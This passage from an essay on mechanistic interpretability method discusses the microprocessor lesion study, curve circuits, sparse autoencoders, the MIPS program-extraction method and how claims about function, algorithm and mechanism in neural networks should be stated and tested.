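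In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. The other 385 were necessary for only one or two of the games, so a researcher might report finding a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this kind of conclusion grossly misleading. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of adding binary digits, and a transistor that only one of these games needs could easily matter for a fourth.

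Other methods misled them in similar ways. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although Jonas and Kording knew these transistors had no direct role in setting that brightness. They also summarised the whole chip's activity with six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But they could recognise the matches only because they already knew the purpose of the 25 signals they compared the patterns with.

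"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" supports Marr's view that complete data about the parts don't reveal what the parts compute. It doesn't show that knowing the function of the whole system is enough. Jonas and Kording knew that the chip was starting a game, and if they hadn't known better, they would still have gone wrong by naming a part after the whole system's behaviour. Researchers made the same kind of mistake when they named the "name movers" in GPT-2 after the task they were studying. Those parts turned out to copy colours too.

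Jonas and Kording suggest making the chip repeat a single mathematical operation, so that damaging a part would reveal more about what that part does. They also think a search for an adder might succeed if researchers understood binary encoding well and could control the inputs and outputs of one region of the chip. A full adder takes two digits and a carry, and returns a digit and a new carry. It is self-dual, so it remains an adder if 0 and 1 are swapped on every wire. But a researcher would still have to know which output wire represents the ones digit and which represents the twos digit.

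The study did not use interchange interventions. In such an intervention, a researcher could copy the contents of one of the chip's memory registers from a run that adds 5 and 2 into a run that adds 3 and 2. If the result changed from 5 to 7, this would be good evidence that the register holds one of the numbers being added. The researcher would need to suspect that the chip was adding, but wouldn't need to know how.

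### Starting with the mechanism

The best case for starting with the parts is a circuit that Chris Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. According to Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the researchers started with individual neurons rather than with a behaviour of the whole network that they wanted to explain. For each neuron in the first five layers, they generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They then sorted the neurons into families by what the images showed, such as lines, colour contrasts, or curves.

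"Curve Circuits" starts with a family of neurons that had seemed to detect curves, and traces their connections back towards the input. Neurons that respond to simple striped patterns feed into neurons for rough lines, which feed into neurons for lines and early curves, and these feed into the curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but its algorithm takes a few sentences to describe.

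The researchers also considered a rival explanation, that the neurons respond to particular curved objects rather than to curves in general. They tested this with artificial images of curves that varied in colour and filling, and the neurons responded to the curves regardless. One member of the team then built a copy of the circuit by setting the weights by hand, and it responded to the same images much as the original did. This shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to produce these responses, although another algorithm might produce them too.

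In this case the researchers found the function through the search. But they had an advantage that people who study language models often lack. The inputs were pictures, so anyone could look at the generated images and recognise a curve. A state deep inside a language model may have no such familiar description.

Vilas and colleagues object to trying to study networks "without a priori theories", a stronger version of this approach that they attribute to Olah. Researchers always choose which components to examine, what to change and which effects to record. For instance, those who looked for meaning in single neurons assumed that these were the right units, and later work suggested that directions in the activations were often better. Vilas and colleagues also mention efforts to map every connection in the brain, which were supposed to explain cognition but, according to a critic they quote,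 "overpromised and underdelivered".

Sparse autoencoders avoid some of these choices. They are small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few active features, without anyone listing the features first. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that someone still has to label each feature afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most. The largest study at the time used up to 34 million features. Some, like one for the Golden Gate Bridge, were easy to label, but it was unclear how many of the others could be labelled as easily.

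Automated labelling doesn't fully solve this problem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that automatically generated labels can score well even on random structure. A good score shows that the label predicts when the feature is active, but not what the rest of the model uses the feature for. Researchers can therefore use unsupervised methods to search without a function in mind, but they still have to establish one before claiming that a feature or circuit computes it.

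### Did researchers need the algorithm in advance?

Davies and Khakzar made a much stronger claim in 2024. To their knowledge, researchers had needed a full description of the algorithm in advance to find each circuit then known in language models, except in small models trained for interpretability research. If they were right, circuit research could only confirm algorithms that someone had already thought of.

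The claim that the function must be fixed first was too strong even then. Wang and colleagues specified only a behaviour before they searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2. They inferred the three-step algorithm from the heads they found. The claim fits causal abstraction better, because researchers need an algorithm before they can align its variables with a network's states.

Later methods weaken the claim further. Neither attribution graphs nor the prompt grouping that Rai and colleagues proposed in 2026 requires researchers to specify an algorithm before finding a circuit. Researchers still need to decide what they want the circuit to explain.

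### Extracting a program from a network

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the step from a network to an algorithm. Their method, MIPS, trains a small recurrent network on a task and turns it into a short Python program, without human examples of how to solve the task. It has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly.
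2. Rewrite the network's weights in a simpler form that leaves its behaviour unchanged.
3. Group the network's internal states into clusters, and treat it as a machine that moves between a limited number of states.
4. Label the clusters with bits or whole numbers, and look for the simplest formulas that describe the moves between them.

For the addition of two binary numbers, the internal states formed four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits, a and b. If c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, the program it produced repeats two rules:

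new a = b XOR c XOR d

new b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

Here a is the digit to write down and b is the carry. This is the binary version of the procedure children learn for decimal numbers. MIPS found the intermediate step of carrying without being given it in the task description.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, or 52%. Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that the networks had learned with 100% accuracy. MIPS solved binary addition but not addition in bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

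Michaud and colleagues report two main causes of failure, both concerning the encoding. In some networks, the states were too noisy or distorted for MIPS to assign the right whole numbers to them. In others, the network tracked something with a continuous quantity instead of a limited set of states. They attribute the failures on tasks that involve finding which number has occurred most often to this second cause.

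Even when the assumption about bits or whole numbers holds, several labellings can fit. Four clusters can be matched with the four pairs of bits in 24 ways, and eight clusters with the eight triples of bits in 40,320 ways. MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. In the binary adder, we could reverse the labels of b so that 1 means "no carry". The program would still add correctly, but the rule for a would need an extra negation, so MIPS would keep the usual labels.

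Whole numbers leave a similar choice. Michaud and colleagues use the example of states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. These are all a whole number of steps of 1.5 apart, so we can write them as

1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2

But we can equally well start counting at zero and write

1.5 × {0, 1, 3, 4} + 1.7

How researchers rewrite the weights also matters. For a network that outputs the sum of the last five numbers it read, MIPS produced a clear program that stores five numbers and adds them. Without the simplification step, it produced a program with five variables that start at values such as 198 and 483 and change by rules that are very hard to follow. Both programs describe the same network, and researchers prefer the first because it is simpler.

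Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer a more general defence of preferring short descriptions. They treat an interpretation as two mappings, one that divides the model into parts and one that describes what they do. These must agree, so that combining the meanings of the parts gives the same result as interpreting the behaviour of the whole. Among interpretations that meet this requirement, they favour the less complex, and they prove that under certain conditions compressing the division into parts leads to explanations that are more concise and closer to human ones. This is a good reason to prefer the clearer program as an explanation, but it is less clearly a reason to think the network computes the sum one way rather than the other.

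MIPS shows that researchers can extract an algorithm without having thought of it first. But the researchers had fixed the function through the training examples, and the inputs and outputs were already labelled as bits or whole numbers. Michaud and colleagues proved that the extracted adder is correct for binary numbers of any length. The proof applies to the extracted program, so it doesn't guarantee that the network would correctly add numbers much longer than those it was tested on.

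### Working in both directions

Vilas and colleagues argue that functions and mechanisms should constrain each other. Researchers can use a proposed function to decide which parts to look for, and what they find can show that the proposal was wrong. They can also rule out a function from the start if a transformer with the network's architecture can't compute it.

They show how this might work for recalling facts. They define a fact as a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as France, "capital" and Paris. The function takes the first two and returns the third. In one possible algorithm, the subject raises the scores of things associated with France, such as Paris, Lyon and the euro, and the relation raises the scores of capitals, such as Paris, Rome and Cairo. The model adds these scores, and Paris scores highest because it is in both groups.

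Vilas and colleagues suggest that a memory of paired patterns could do this. In each pair, the first pattern matches a subject such as "France" and the second raises the scores of things associated with it. Since MLPs can store such pairs, researchers can look there for weights that respond strongly to the subject, paired with weights that raise the scores of its attributes. They should find these in a trained model but not in an untrained one.

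The results could lead researchers to revise the algorithm or the function. If the model adds up two lists, its mistakes should often be items from one list, like Lyon or Rome. If they are not, the model may instead have stored an answer for each combination of subject and relation. If it repeats popular misconceptions as readily as facts, "recalling what texts usually say" would describe the function better than "recalling facts".

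Kästner and Crook also describe discovery as a cycle. Researchers divide a behaviour into smaller functions, assign these to parts of the network, rebuild the system from the parts, and revise their account when the rebuilt system behaves differently. They use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to show why this is useful. CLIP can mistake an apple for a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers wouldn't have predicted this mistake from tests on ordinary photographs, but they could explain it once they found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. They learned from this mechanism that CLIP's function was not simply to recognise objects.

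He and colleagues accept the same two-way constraints but emphasise the function more. In their example, researchers studying deception might look for circuits that become active when a model gives false answers. But before they can say that a circuit produces lies, they have to decide what distinguishes a lie from a mistake in an AI system, and what counts as successful deception. They can't settle this by ablation. He and colleagues think research has neglected such questions and concentrated on parts and connections. They recommend that each study state whether its main claim is about the function, the algorithm or the implementation.

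Researchers studying deception need a clear definition of the function early on so that they know which examples to collect, whereas those studying curve detectors could define it later. Going back and forth between the function and the circuit seems the most realistic account of how researchers work. But if they revise their description of the function whenever a result doesn't fit, they may end up with one that no result could have contradicted.

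### Before the search or before the claim

Much of the dispute disappears if we separate searching for a circuit from claiming that it computes a particular function. Researchers can search without knowing the function, as the work on curves shows. But Marr's caution is justified when they make the claim. They have to state the function first, because nobody can test the claim without knowing which inputs it covers, how to read the inputs and outputs, and what the circuit should do in each case.

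Researchers who infer a function from some data should also test it on other data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares interpretability with psychology, where questionable research practices had led to many false positives. One of psychology's remedies was pre-registration, in which researchers record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect the data. Similarly, an interpretability researcher could explore a network freely, then write down the function a circuit seems to compute before testing that description on new prompts.

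Writing the claim down first isn't enough if the test is too easy to pass. Vilas and colleagues recommend asking how likely a method would be to reveal that a mechanism is absent. By this standard, the interventions behind the coset account of shuffling were a weak test. Vilas and colleagues also suggest trying methods on systems whose design we know, and Jonas and Kording recommend the microprocessor for this.

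Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state explicitly what quantity they want to measure, which interventions they allow, and which explanations fit their evidence equally well. They base this on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between evidence about correlations, about the effects of interventions, and about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. If a probe can predict from a model's activations whether the model will refuse a request, this shows a correlation. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, this shows that the change affects refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the same change would work against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

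Joshi and colleagues consider claims about particular cases the hardest to verify, such as the claim that a model would have refused a certain harmful request if some activation had been different. In one respect, such claims are easier to test for a network than for a patient or an economy, because researchers can rerun the network on the same request and change that activation. It is harder to test the claim that the model would have refused if it had "recognised the request as harmful", because researchers then need to know which change to the activations amounts to recognition, and that requires a claim about what the activations represent.

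*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) likewise calls for researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, and audits ten papers on circuits, probes and related methods. Stated assumptions can still be false, but readers can see which claims depend on them.

### What each kind of claim requires

The heads in GPT-2 that respond to repeated names can illustrate what researchers need to settle before they make each kind of claim.

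| Claim | What it presupposes | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location: "the signal about repetition comes from these heads" | A division of the network into parts, and a set of prompts | Restoring these heads restores the signal, and searches on new samples of prompts find them again | Other heads, or heads chosen at random, do just as well |
| Causal role: "changing their output changes the answer" | A measure of the answer, and a choice of replacement values | The answer changes as predicted on new prompts | The effect disappears with other reasonable replacements, or depends on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use |
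| Function: "they detect repeated tokens" | An encoding of inputs and outputs, and a range of inputs that the claim covers | The heads respond as predicted where rival functions would give different results | They regularly respond differently within that range |
| Algorithm: "they compare the current token with every earlier one" | A function, a level of detail, and a limit on alignment maps | Changes to intermediate values have the predicted effects, and the steps predict new errors | A rival algorithm fits equally well within the same limits, or predicts the errors better |
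| Content: "their output represents where the name first occurred" | A theory of content, and evidence that doesn't already assume the algorithm | The output varies with the position, later heads use it, and a wrong value explains a wrong answer | Another property fits better when the two come apart |

Claims about a circuit's location and causal role require a behaviour to measure, but not a specified function. Researchers can establish that certain heads matter while still unsure what those heads compute. Claims about a circuit's algorithm do require a function, because an algorithm has to compute something. If researchers revise the function, they have to check whether the algorithm still computes it.

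All five claims are about the model itself. Researchers sometimes also want to learn about the subject a model was trained on, such as how people process grammar. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends treating a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about that subject, which needs independent evidence from the relevant field.

Evidence against one of the claims may not count against the others. For example, the heads respond to repetitions among random tokens. This counts against the description "they detect repeated names" if that means only names, but not against the claims about the heads' location and causal role.
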